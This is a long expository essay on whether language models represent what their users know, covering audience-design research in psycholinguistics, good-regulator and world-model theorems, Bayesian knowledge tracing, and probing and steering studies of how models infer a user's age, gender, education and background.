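Psycholinguists call fitting an utterance to a listener "audience design", and they have argued for decades over how much it requires speakers to work out what the listener knows.

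Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge*, discuss how people can refer to things when doing so seems to require endless layers of knowledge. If Ann mentions "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", Bob has to know which film she means, he has to know that she knows it, she has to know that he knows that, and so on. Clark and Marshall propose that, instead of checking each layer, people rely on evidence that the speaker, the listener and the thing in question were openly present together. If Ann and Bob see each other looking at a candle on the table between them, Ann can infer in one step that they both know about the candle.

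A speaker judging what her listener, Bob, knows has to assume more when her evidence is weaker. If they can both see a candle, she need only assume that he is rational and is paying attention to it at the same time as she is. If they have only talked about a candle, she must also assume that he understood her and remembers. If she relies on his belonging to a group, such as educated Americans or psychiatrists, she must assume that he does belong and that everyone in the group knows the thing. In a typed conversation, a language model has only talk and group membership to go on, and surface cues mislead it when these assumptions are false. For example, a teacher may paste a paragraph she has barely looked at, use "p-value" without understanding it, or teach a science without having learned what scientists supposedly all know.

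Clark and Marshall's evidence that people take a shortcut comes partly from children. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon of someone thinking about another person's thoughts about them, yet children of six to eight mostly use phrases like "the dog" appropriately. Still, the shortcut gives Ann a stored belief, a single entry that she and Bob both know about the candle. A surface cue can lead to a representation of what someone knows, so finding that a model relies on cues wouldn't show that it lacks one.

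Horton and Keysar (1996) concluded that people first plan an utterance without regard to the listener, then check the plan for violations of common ground, meaning what speaker and listener take to be shared. In their study, *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, people described objects to a listener, with helpful context that either both could see or only the speaker could see. Speakers with no time limit took into account which context the listener could see. Speakers under time pressure relied on private and shared context equally.

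Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialogue*, disagree. They reanalysed an experiment in which a speaker and a listener had settled on a name for an object. Listeners were slower to find the object when that speaker switched to a new name for no apparent reason than when a newcomer used the new name. According to the reanalysis, such effects can arise early, and Brennan and Hanna see no good evidence that early processing has to be egocentric. Their data concern people understanding speech, whereas Horton and Keysar's concern people producing it, so both findings can be true.

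Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, explain how speakers could adapt early to a listener without any special model of that person. On their account, a listener acts as a reminder like any other. Being with a friend makes memories connected with that friend easier to retrieve, so the speaker talks about what comes to mind, which is mostly what the two of them share. The University of Edinburgh course page *Common Ground* describes an experiment by Horton that is consistent with this, in which people retrieved a word faster when the partner they associated with it was present.

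If speakers rely on ordinary memory to adjust to their listeners, they should make ordinary memory errors. Horton and Gerrig looked for such errors in ten-minute stretches of 40 telephone calls between friends or relatives. They found 12 mistakes about what the two people had told each other, and in 10 of these the speaker told the listener something they had already heard as if it were new. They also found 7 mistakes about general knowledge, and in 5 of these the speaker assumed the listener knew more than they did. One caller, when asked what the "X five hundred directories" were, replied "how can you not know?" The counts are small and include only mistakes that somebody remarked on. But the second pattern agrees with research that Horton and Gerrig cite, in which students who recognised a face overestimated how many other students would. A language model that used its own knowledge to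 estimate the user's would overestimate what nearly every user knows.

*The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production* (2005) tested the account more directly with 24 groups of three students. One student, the director, described picture cards to one partner for four rounds and then to the other for four rounds. Some directors described birds and dogs to one partner and fish and frogs to the other, which made it easy to remember who had seen what. The other directors described two animals of every kind to each partner. In two final rounds, the directors described all 16 cards to each partner. Directors with the easier memory task reworked 57% of their earlier descriptions for cards new to the partner and 35% for familiar ones. With the harder task, the figures were 44% and 36%. Directors in both conditions took about 2.3 seconds to get to the substance of a description,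 so those with the harder task didn't slow down to compensate, though they were under no time pressure.

This shows that memory limits adaptation, but not that speakers have no model of the listener, because such a model would also have to come from memory. Horton and Gerrig later reviewed the evidence in *Revisiting the Memory-Based Processing Approach to Common Ground* (2016), partly to clarify what the account does not imply.

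The experiments in *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience* come closer to knowledge tracking. Speakers learned names for cartoon monsters with two partners, both actors working for the experimenters. If one partner acted inattentive while the group was learning the names, speakers later gave that partner fuller descriptions. Inattention during an earlier, unrelated task had no such effect. Both partners had been present for every name, so a speaker who assumed that people know what they were present for would have treated them alike. These speakers responded to whether each partner was likely to have learned the names.

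*Attenuating information in spoken communication* (Galati and Brennan, 2010) shows most clearly how little a speaker may need to keep track of. Ellen Bard and colleagues had found that speakers pronounce a name less clearly the second time they use it, even to a new listener, and had concluded that people articulate for their own convenience. Galati and Brennan objected that the study never had speakers repeat a name to the same listener, so it couldn't show whether they spoke more clearly for new listeners.

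Twenty speakers watched a Road Runner cartoon and retold it three times, twice to one listener and once to another, with the order of the two retellings varied. Listeners who had already heard the story got about 2.5 percentage points fewer of its 85 events than new listeners did, nearly one word fewer per event, and less detail. Speakers didn't shorten the story when they retold it to somebody new, so they weren't simply tired of it. In a second experiment, 40 other students heard recordings of the same words taken from each telling and rated their clarity out of 5. On retellings, words spoken to the new listener averaged 3.67 and words spoken to the old one averaged 3.38, although this difference was only marginal when the analysis allowed for variation between words. The effects are small, perhaps because the speakers were told to be as detailed as possible every time.

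Galati and Brennan argue that a "one-bit" model, which records only whether the listener has heard the story before, would be enough for all of this. That one fact affects which events the speaker includes, how many words they get and how clearly the speaker pronounces them, much as thirst affects several behaviors in Whiten's example. But the bit applies to the story as a whole, so it doesn't record which parts the listener remembers. Speakers also kept only loose track of which wording they had used with whom. Galati and Brennan add that their design can't separate what the listener knew from what speaker and listener knew they shared. Separating the two would require some listeners to hear the story first from somebody else.

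People take these shortcuts because conversation is fast and memory is limited. A language model may need them less, because it can draw on the whole conversation every time it produces a token. The human results show how much adaptation a very coarse record can support, but not which record, if any, a given model keeps.

### Contrasts that separate the explanations

Experiments on common ground in people suggest how to test a model. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, set out a criterion that an experiment must meet to show that people used common ground, and found that some well-known kinds of study don't meet it. Speakers and listeners often know the same things, and when they do, a speaker who consults only her own knowledge will seem to take the listener's into account. With language models, a user's wording and knowledge are usually correlated, so researchers have to vary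 them separately.

One way to test whether a model relies on surface cues alone is to compare its replies to two users who write alike but know different things. Suppose both users are asked what a p-value means in a study comparing two catalysts. One writes "the probability of a result at least this good if the catalysts are equal", and the other writes "the probability that the catalysts are equal after a result at least this good". The vocabulary and tone are almost identical, but only the first answer is right. Both users then ask the model the same question about a different study. A model that only matched their register or counted their technical terms would give them the same reply, whereas a model that tracked what they know would warn only the second user about the misreading. A model could also give that warning by repeating a stock correction, so a careful researcher would add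 misconceptions about invented terms that no training text contains.

Galati and Brennan's design also works in a group chat. In one version, the model explains the null hypothesis to one member, and then the teacher joins, unable to see the earlier messages, and asks about her p-value. In the other version, she is there from the start. The two chats contain the same words, but the line announcing her arrival appears in a different place. If the model assumes that everyone knows a term once it has explained it, it will skip the definition in both chats. If it tracks who has heard what, it will define the term again when the teacher has joined late.

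The reverse contrast varies the wording of the question while the user's knowledge stays the same. The teacher gives the same account of her training each time, but her question appears in her own words, in a statistician's phrasing, or as a hasty text message. The style of the reply may reasonably vary, so the measure should be which terms the model explains rather than how hard the prose is to read. Wording is still evidence of knowledge, since people who write like statisticians usually are statisticians, and a model that represented its users very well would take that into account. The contrast is therefore fair only if the conversation establishes what she knows so firmly that phrasing should add almost nothing. A few correct and incorrect answers from her would establish that better than a job title.

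Conflicting cues are the most revealing, particularly when one sentence changes what a cue is evidence of. Suppose the teacher's message contains a dense paragraph of statistics, and the researcher compares the replies with and without the added sentence "a referee wrote that, and I don't know what half of it means". The technical words are all still there, so a model that adds up vocabulary should hardly change its answer. A model that uses the words as evidence of what the teacher knows should stop counting them and explain more. The researcher can then change the addition to "a referee wrote that, and I've told him why it's wrong". The teacher still didn't write the words, but she now plainly understands them, so the second model should drop the explanations again. A rule that discounts pasted text handles the first addition but fails on the second. A skeptic can always add a rule for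 that case, but each new combination of source, reader and claim will need another.

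## What adaptation logically requires a model to represent

No finite set of experiments can prove that a language model must represent what its users know, because a skeptic can always revise the explanation that it relies on surface cues to fit the results. A theorem might prove it by showing that any system that adapts well enough must have such a representation, however it works internally. Several results look like that theorem, but the ones that clearly apply to language models prove little, and the stronger results make assumptions that a chat assistant doesn't meet.

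### The least that adaptation requires

Let $K$ be whether the user knows the term "null hypothesis", and let $H$ be all the text the model has in front of it, up to the token it is about to produce. ($H$ stood for uncertainty in the earlier formula for mutual information.) Let $Z$ be the full set of activations at one layer, at every position in the text, and $Y$ the next token. What the user knows can reach the next token only through the text and then the activations. Whenever variables form a chain like this, $K \to H \to Z \to Y$, it follows that

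$$I(K;Y) \le I(K;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits as before. The proof is short. Once we know $Z$, the token tells us nothing more about $K$, so $Z$ and $Y$ together carry exactly $I(K;Z)$ bits about it. They also carry $I(K;Y)$ bits plus whatever $Z$ adds to $Y$, and that addition can't be negative. For a longer reply, the argument applies to each token in turn, with the reply so far counted as part of $H$.

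Suppose half of all users know a term, and the next token begins a definition for 80% of those who don't and 20% of those who do. That token carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether the user knows the term, so the activations at every layer must carry at least that much. We therefore don't need a probe to establish that a model whose answers vary with what its users know has activations that carry information about that knowledge.

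The result is weak because it holds at every layer, including the first, where each token is just a list of numbers standing for that token. The words "never studied statistics" are evidence about the teacher, and numbers that merely encode those words carry the same evidence. A model that counts technical terms or copies the style of the question also satisfies the inequality.

The text determines the activations, so they can't hold more information about the teacher than it does. A model that represented her knowledge separately from the cues to it would therefore have the same information in a different form, in which a failed quiz and a plain admission led to the same state. The inequality doesn't restrict the form. $I(K;Z)$ also depends on who the users are. If every beginner started pasting in questions written by statisticians, it could fall almost to zero without any change to the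 model's parameters.

### Users who need different answers

A policy, or rule for producing an answer from a conversation, can treat two users alike if the same answer suits both, however much their knowledge differs. Which users it must distinguish depends on the questions people ask.

Suppose that 40% of users know both chemistry and statistics, 40% know neither, 10% know only chemistry, like the teacher, and 10% know only statistics. Each kind of user asks about the two fields equally often. An answer is wrong if it explains what the user already knows or fails to explain what she doesn't. Suppose also that the model identifies every user perfectly but keeps only one bit, "expert" or "novice". It makes no mistakes with the 80% of users who are the same in both fields. For the teacher, either rating is right for one field and wrong for the other, so half of her questions get the wrong answer.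 The overall error rate is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.10$$

An evaluator who looked only at total accuracy would see 90%, even though the model does no better than a coin toss for the teacher. If users with uneven knowledge made up 2% of all users instead of 20%, total accuracy would be 99%.

Adding a second bit, so that each field has its own, removes every error. A single bit is also enough if the model sets it after reading the question, because the bit can then represent whether the user knows the field she is asking about. A transformer can do this because attention lets it use the whole conversation when it processes the question. So even perfect adaptation to users with uneven knowledge doesn't require the model to keep a record of what they know in each field.

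If there are 20 concepts and knowledge of each is independent of the others, there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 kinds of user. A table with a row for each would be impractical, because a million training conversations would provide less than one example per row on average. Storing a separate variable for each concept takes only 20 variables, and training can improve each one using every conversation that bears on its concept. This is a good reason to expect training to favour something like item-level variables if it has to handle many combinations. The argument isn't a proof, and it overstates the difficulty, because knowledge of real concepts is correlated, so one or two ratings capture much of the variation. A question that involves three of the 20 concepts also calls for at most eight different replies.

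### Good regulators

The best-known claim that success requires a model is the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that counteracts disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that regulators must make models, and that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

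Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any one situation must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it may as well always choose the same action. So the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, which is all "model" means in the theorem. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators can do just as well without being models, though they would be needlessly complex.

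In the teacher's case, the system is the reader and what she knows, the regulator's action is to define a term or not, and the outcome is what the reader understands afterward. An assistant that defines "null hypothesis" for everyone counts as a model of every reader, because its action is a constant function of the reader's knowledge. Uniform outcomes are also an odd measure of success, since an assistant that baffled all its users in the same way would achieve them perfectly.

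Thobani (2024) makes the same complaint in general terms in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, arguing that the theorem defines a model so loosely that systems with no internal model qualify. He says it lacks a requirement that the model make predictions that stand for variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a replacement in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. They show that whenever an agent successfully regulates something, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with sensory information. These beliefs come from the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the assistant that defines everything as having the unchanging belief that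 its reader might know anything or nothing.

John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby also let the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. In his repaired version, the regulator receives some information and chooses what to keep before learning which of many possible tasks it faces. If it must perform optimally while keeping as little as possible, and any two different estimates of the system's state would call for different choices on some possible task, then what it keeps must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state, given what it saw.

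This rules out the single rating in the chemistry example. If an assistant had to write the shortest possible note about the teacher before learning which field she would ask about, and then answer without mistakes, the note would have to cover her knowledge of both fields. But an ordinary chat model keeps the whole conversation, so it never has to write the note. The theorem is more relevant to an assistant that carries only a brief summary of its user between conversations. Even then, it describes what an optimal assistant would keep, and real ones may not keep the same information.

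### Robust agents and general agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to that environment. Regret is the amount by which an agent's results fall short of the best possible, and the model becomes exact as regret goes to zero. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep judging patients' risks well without retraining, she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

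The proof works by varying the changes and watching for the point at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose that defining "null hypothesis" helps a reader who doesn't know it exactly as much as it annoys one who does, so the best policy is to define it whenever the reader is less than 50% likely to know it. A researcher tells an optimal assistant that a random fraction $q$ of chemistry teachers have just learned the term, and raises $q$ until the assistant stops defining it. If the switch comes at $q = 0.375$, then

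$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5$$

where $p$ is the chance that a teacher already knew the term, so $p = 0.2$. The assistant never stated that figure, but its choices give it away. With enough changes of this kind, a researcher could also recover how a degree, a course and a correct answer bear on what someone knows.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has happened, that it can handle changes to every relevant variable, and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. The first assumption is often reasonable, since a user can tell a chat assistant that she has just taken a course. The third is false, because an explanation is meant to change what the reader knows. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title indicates an extension to such cases. The second assumption is the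 serious obstacle to applying the theorem. An assistant would have to handle every relevant change, including the conflicting cues in the previous section, such as a dense paragraph from a referee whom the teacher has proved wrong. Whether any assistant can do so is an empirical question.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their agent has to pursue goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, with a failure rate no more than a fraction $\delta$ worse than the best possible agent's. For any such agent, a researcher can calculate from its choices an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

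$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method estimates the probability that an action produces a certain result by offering the agent a choice between two goals, getting that result at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or getting it more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches gives the estimate. If a particular explanation works half the time and the agent is optimal for goals of 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the agent is optimal for goals of 201 steps, it is off by at most 0.05.

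Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as goals got longer. They also prove that an agent that aims only at the next state needs no such model. Its choices show which action is best, but any particular probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. An assistant that answers one-off questions is close to this case, unlike a tutor planning a term's lessons.

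A chat assistant doesn't meet most of the theorem's other assumptions. The agent must observe its environment in full, but the assistant can't directly observe what the teacher knows. Every state must be reachable from every other, but once the teacher has heard of the null hypothesis, she can't go back to never having heard of it. The agent must also act deterministically, but most chat assistants choose their words partly at random.

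Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers both cases and requires low regret only on average, which makes its results the closest fit to a chat assistant. Nayebi's agent bets on what will follow a given sequence of actions. An assistant answering the teacher might bet on whether she will ask what "null hypothesis" means if the reply uses the term without defining it.

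He shows that an agent can't do well if its memory treats two histories as the same when they call for opposite, confident bets. Where the bets fall into separate fields, the limit for field $i$ is

$$m_i \le \frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c}, \qquad c = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Here $m_i$ is how often a random pair of histories leads to the same memory state even though a random bet in that field has opposite answers for them. $\bar\delta$ is the average regret, $p_i$ is the share of bets that concern the field, and $\gamma$ is how far from even the odds must be for a bet to count. Suppose the average regret is 1%, and only bets where one history makes the outcome at least 90% likely and the other at most 10% count, so that $\gamma$ is 0.4. If half of the bets are about statistics, the agent can merge conflicting histories in at most 4.5% of cases. If 1% of the bets are about statistics, the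 bound is 225%, which rules nothing out. So if statistics seldom comes up, an agent can be excellent on average without distinguishing people who know statistics from people who don't.

Bets at even odds reveal only which outcome an agent thinks more likely, and Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's bets don't generally determine how likely it thinks that outcome is. A model that only decides whether to define a term needs to estimate only whether the user's knowledge is above or below the cutoff for defining it. Under Nayebi's theorem, an agent must not merge certain histories, but it never has to merge any. A transformer that keeps the whole conversation in its context can therefore satisfy the theorem without representing the user.

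Even where the assumptions hold, Richens and colleagues state that their theorem places the causal model in the agent's policy and does not establish how the agent uses it. A causal model that a researcher can reconstruct from an assistant's choices could exist inside the assistant as one variable, as many separate exceptions, or in a form that nobody would recognise as a representation of a user.

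### Predicting the listener or learning the result

The gap between a policy and the process behind it is easiest to see with a speaker who really does consult a model of the listener. In the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, a speaker chooses words by calculating how a listener would take them. With a term added for what the listener knows, the formula is

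$$S(u \mid w, k) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(w \mid u, k) - C(u)]\big)$$

The speaker wants to convey $w$ and is considering the utterance $u$. The probability that a listener with knowledge $k$ would arrive at $w$ on hearing $u$ is $L(w \mid u, k)$. The penalty on the utterance, for example for its length, is $C(u)$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours better options. The $\propto$ means the speaker rescales the results to add up to 1.

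Suppose the speaker wants to convey what a p-value of 0.03 means and can use one of two sentences. The short one, "p = 0.03", has a cost of 0, and the long one, which explains the coin tosses, has a cost of 0.3. Any listener understands the long sentence. A statistician also understands the short one, but a beginner has a 50% chance of reading it correctly. With $\alpha = 4$, the speaker uses the long sentence 23% of the time with statisticians and 83% of the time with beginners.

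A neural network could learn those two percentages from examples of what this speaker does, without any step that predicts how a listener would react. For these two kinds of listener, no test of their outputs could distinguish the network from the speaker. Suppose both are then told that the reader takes a p-value to be the chance that the catalysts are equal, so she has only a 10% chance of reading the short sentence correctly. The speaker replaces 0.5 with 0.1 in the formula and almost certainly chooses the long sentence. The network has no such number to replace, so whether it adjusts depends on whether its training included similar enough cases.

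Richens and Everitt's result suggests that if a model adjusted correctly to every change of this kind, its policy would contain everything the speaker's calculation uses. The model might only have learned the results of the calculation for a very wide range of cases, or training could have produced layers that carry out something like the calculation each time, because a transformer has many steps in which to do so. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which.

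### User models outside the language model

Some designers avoid the question by keeping track of the user in a separate program. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for computer tutors. The tutor stores one number for each skill, the probability $p$ that the student has mastered it, and updates it after every answer:

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g} \;\text{ if right}, \qquad p' = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-g)} \;\text{ if wrong}$$

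$$p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')\,t$$

A student who has the skill answers wrongly with probability $s$, and one who lacks it guesses correctly with probability $g$ and learns it at each step with probability $t$. Suppose a teacher starts with an estimate of $p = 0.2$ that a student understands null hypotheses, with $s = 0.1$, $g = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.53, and adjusting for the chance that she has just learned the skill raises it to 0.58. If her next answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.15, and the same adjustment raises it to 0.23.

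This is a user model by almost any standard. It has a separate number for each skill, and errors in these numbers can explain the tutor's mistakes. The tutor can discard the student's answers and keep only the numbers, much as in Wentworth's theorem. But the method needs questions matched to skills and answers marked right or wrong, which free conversation rarely supplies. It also cannot represent a false belief. A teacher who thinks 0.03 is the chance that the catalysts are equal and one who has no idea what it means both give a wrong answer, and the estimates of their skill fall by the same amount.

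*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that attaches a separate user model to a language model. COMPASS explains plans produced by automated planners, such as a plan for three robots and a worker on a building site. It sorts users into profiles, such as AI expert, domain expert in finance or administration, and non-expert. Within each profile, it treats the user's levels of attention and understanding as hidden and estimates them from the output of a fallible predictor, which the designers assume is available. It then picks the level of detail, tone and format that it expects the user to accept most readily, and writes those choices into the language model's instructions.

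To judge what users will accept, it counts how often people with the same profile have accepted or rejected explanations written with each option. The estimated acceptance rate is

$$r = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}$$

and the value of the option is $5 + 15\kappa\, r^{0.88}$, where $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the user's hidden state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. After seven acceptances and one rejection, $r$ is 0.8, and the option is worth about 17.3 for a user it suits and 11.2 for one it doesn't. Because the user's state is hidden, COMPASS weights these values by how likely it considers each state.

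These numbers measure acceptance, and people can accept an explanation that they have misunderstood. The counts are also kept per profile, so COMPASS has no record of which terms a particular person knows. A finance officer with a degree in probability gets the same profile as her colleagues. The language model is told only that it is writing for a domain expert who cares about cost and high-level risk, which doesn't settle whether it should explain what a success probability of 95% means.

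## How models infer a user's age, education and background

COMPASS keeps its user profiles in a separate program, where anyone can read them. To find out whether an ordinary language model has learned anything similar, researchers have to search its activations. Most have looked for general traits such as age, gender, education and wealth rather than for knowledge. A researcher can state a trait in one sentence, and the best answers to many everyday requests, such as what to wear to a wedding, depend on it. Early studies mainly showed that activations contain information about these traits. Later studies did more to test whether the model uses this information, and whether it describes the user or only the subject of the conversation.

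### A display of the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They couldn't find real conversations labelled with these traits, so they had two language models generate 13,900 conversations by playing users of a given kind. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. On held-out conversations, the best probes picked the right category 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

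These figures probably overstate how well the probes would work on real users. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a check, recovered the assigned trait in 88% to 95% of conversations for age, gender and status, but it couldn't reliably determine education unless the user stated it. The education probe was still 96% accurate, perhaps because the role-playing models wrote their "high school" and "college" users in ways that are easy to tell apart but have little to do with how real people write.

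To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards one end of the trait and then the other, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to the type of user. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 80% to 93% of the questions when the steering used the probes described above, and on 93% to 100% when it used probes trained on activations at the end of the user's last message. The second set of probes was slightly worse at identifying the traits, so the direction that best identifies a trait is not necessarily the one that influences the model most.

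Steering sometimes changed what the model presented as fact, as well as its style. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as low status, it said there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues then displayed the probes' predictions to 19 people as they chatted. For age, gender and education, the predictions were right 78% of the time after six turns. One man kept receiving suggestions for dresses while the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman, and the researchers saw several cases in which the prediction was wrong about the person but consistent with the reply. These errors are more informative than the accuracy figure because the third test requires cases in which a mistaken state explains a mistaken answer, but they are anecdotes from a small study.

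Viegas (2024), a co-author of the dashboard paper, asked in a talk whether the probe captures "the attributes of users or merely the attributes of their words". The example was a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", for whom the probe predicts "wealthy". Steering doesn't answer the question, because a direction that represented only talk of expensive things would also make a model recommend expensive hotels. A better check would be a user who writes that he washes his employer's Rolls-Royce, since he mentions an expensive car without suggesting that he is wealthy.

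In their 2025 workshop paper *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues split the question into two steps. They measured how a user's traits change the model's internal state, and then how editing that state changes its replies to 120 requests. Across several open models, editing the state had the same effect as stating the trait in the prompt, and the prices of suggested items rose gradually as the researchers increased the user's status in the model's internal state. Probes trained on invented conversations also identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users 89.5% of the time, so the gender probe is unlikely to have learned only quirks of role-play. But men and women on Reddit tend to write about different things, so the subject of the comments could still account for the result.

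### When hobbies outweigh the user's own statement

If a model represents a user as a person, what she says about herself should affect that representation more than her food preferences do. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 14,000 templated conversations. Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated a trait ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or revealed none. Six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character followed, with items that were either neutral or stereotypically linked to some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra category for "no information".

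When users had said nothing about their background, the models inferred it from stereotypes. The probe on Google's Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations after requests about things stereotypically linked to Asian people, compared with 7.4% after neutral requests. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

In the more demanding condition, users stated one identity and then asked about things associated with another, such as when a man asks for advice on clothing design. In Llama, the probe then predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma, the probe often favored the stereotyped gender. For users who had said they were non-binary, for example, it chose the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one. When asked for advice or a story that depended on the user's gender, Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers.

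The item-level account predicts that a user's plain statement about themselves will persist, but here a few later requests about hobbies could outweigh it. This looks more like a running total of associations. The models had registered the statements, since they kept most stated traits when the later requests were neutral.

Steering towards the stated identity largely restored it. Steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often than before in their replies to indirect questions. The probe had learned to recognise introductions that mentioned no trait, and steering in that direction evidently did not leave the models without an opinion about the user.

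### Telling the user from the neighbour

A probe that detects the word "rich" will be right about most people who write it. To remove that shortcut, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses training prompts that also describe other people, such as "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to distinguish the user's trait from the other person's. The study covers four open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. In the three larger ones, the probe ranks a randomly chosen rich user above a randomly chosen poor user more than 98% of the time, and the results for race and gender are just as good.

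This is close to the contrast between "I have studied statistics but my colleague has not" and its reverse. The activations record which person a trait belongs to, at least when the user states the trait outright. The evidence is weaker for traits that users only imply, because the probes again respond to cues associated with a group. Across 50 occupations, the gender that the probe inferred from a user's job in Qwen3 had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the real share of women in that job. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also compare the probe's readings in that model with the genders of the people described in the text. For occupations the correlation was 0.80, which suggests that the model learned its stereotypes from such text.

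Steering along these directions changed the models' guesses about the user's first name, neighbourhood and parents' country of origin. Because these questions ask almost directly about the trait, the results are better evidence that the directions affect guesses about the user than that they affect answers to ordinary requests.

### The person or the topic

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied an ordinary kind of help, film recommendations, in five open models. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, and one conversation in each pair contained cues about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. They used activation patching to find the layers through which the cues affected the reply. At those layers, larger differences between the paired activations correlated with larger shifts in the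 recommendations (up to 0.87). Cues associated with white users did not shift the recommendations in any of the models, and the correlation for those cues was weak.

They then removed the direction for one trait while the model was answering. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of race-stereotyped films. But stereotyped content for the targeted trait fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, and stereotyped content for the other trait barely changed in only 3 of those 7. The researchers also chose the removal strength that worked best in each setting, which could be well above the strength needed to delete the direction.

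This is good evidence of use, but the Rolls-Royce objection still applies. A conversation that mentions Kwanzaa is partly about Kwanzaa, and a model could recommend related films just because they fit the topic. Yan and colleagues say their design can't separate this effect from the effect of a representation of the user's identity.

### Decoders trained on what the model takes to be true

Most of these probes are trained on labels that describe the user correctly. But a model may infer the wrong trait, and its replies should then reflect that mistake. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Transluce, therefore uses the beliefs revealed by the model's replies as labels, instead of the user's true traits. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If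 the model gives the rate for the euro, and answers "what is the capital?" with "Paris", it is treating the user as French. To measure this, the researchers collect several replies, have another language model judge which value of the trait each one assumes, if any, and average the judgements.

One proposal sets two criteria for any method that claims to extract a user model. Consistency means that the method's reading of the activations matches the belief about the user that the model's behavior reveals. Control means that editing the activations until the method reads a different value changes the model's replies to match.

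Their own method uses a decoder, a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. The idea comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). Training the decoder takes four steps.

1. The researchers write short instructions that reveal a trait, such as that the user exercises a few times each month, and pair them with questions whose answers depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day. They cover 80 attributes.
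2. They keep only the pairs for which the model's replies reveal the intended belief. About a fifth survive for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a quarter for the version with 70 billion.
3. They save the activations at the user's question but not at the instruction that states the trait, so the decoder can't simply read off the statement.
4. They insert these activations into a copy of the same model, follow them with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and train the copy to answer correctly.

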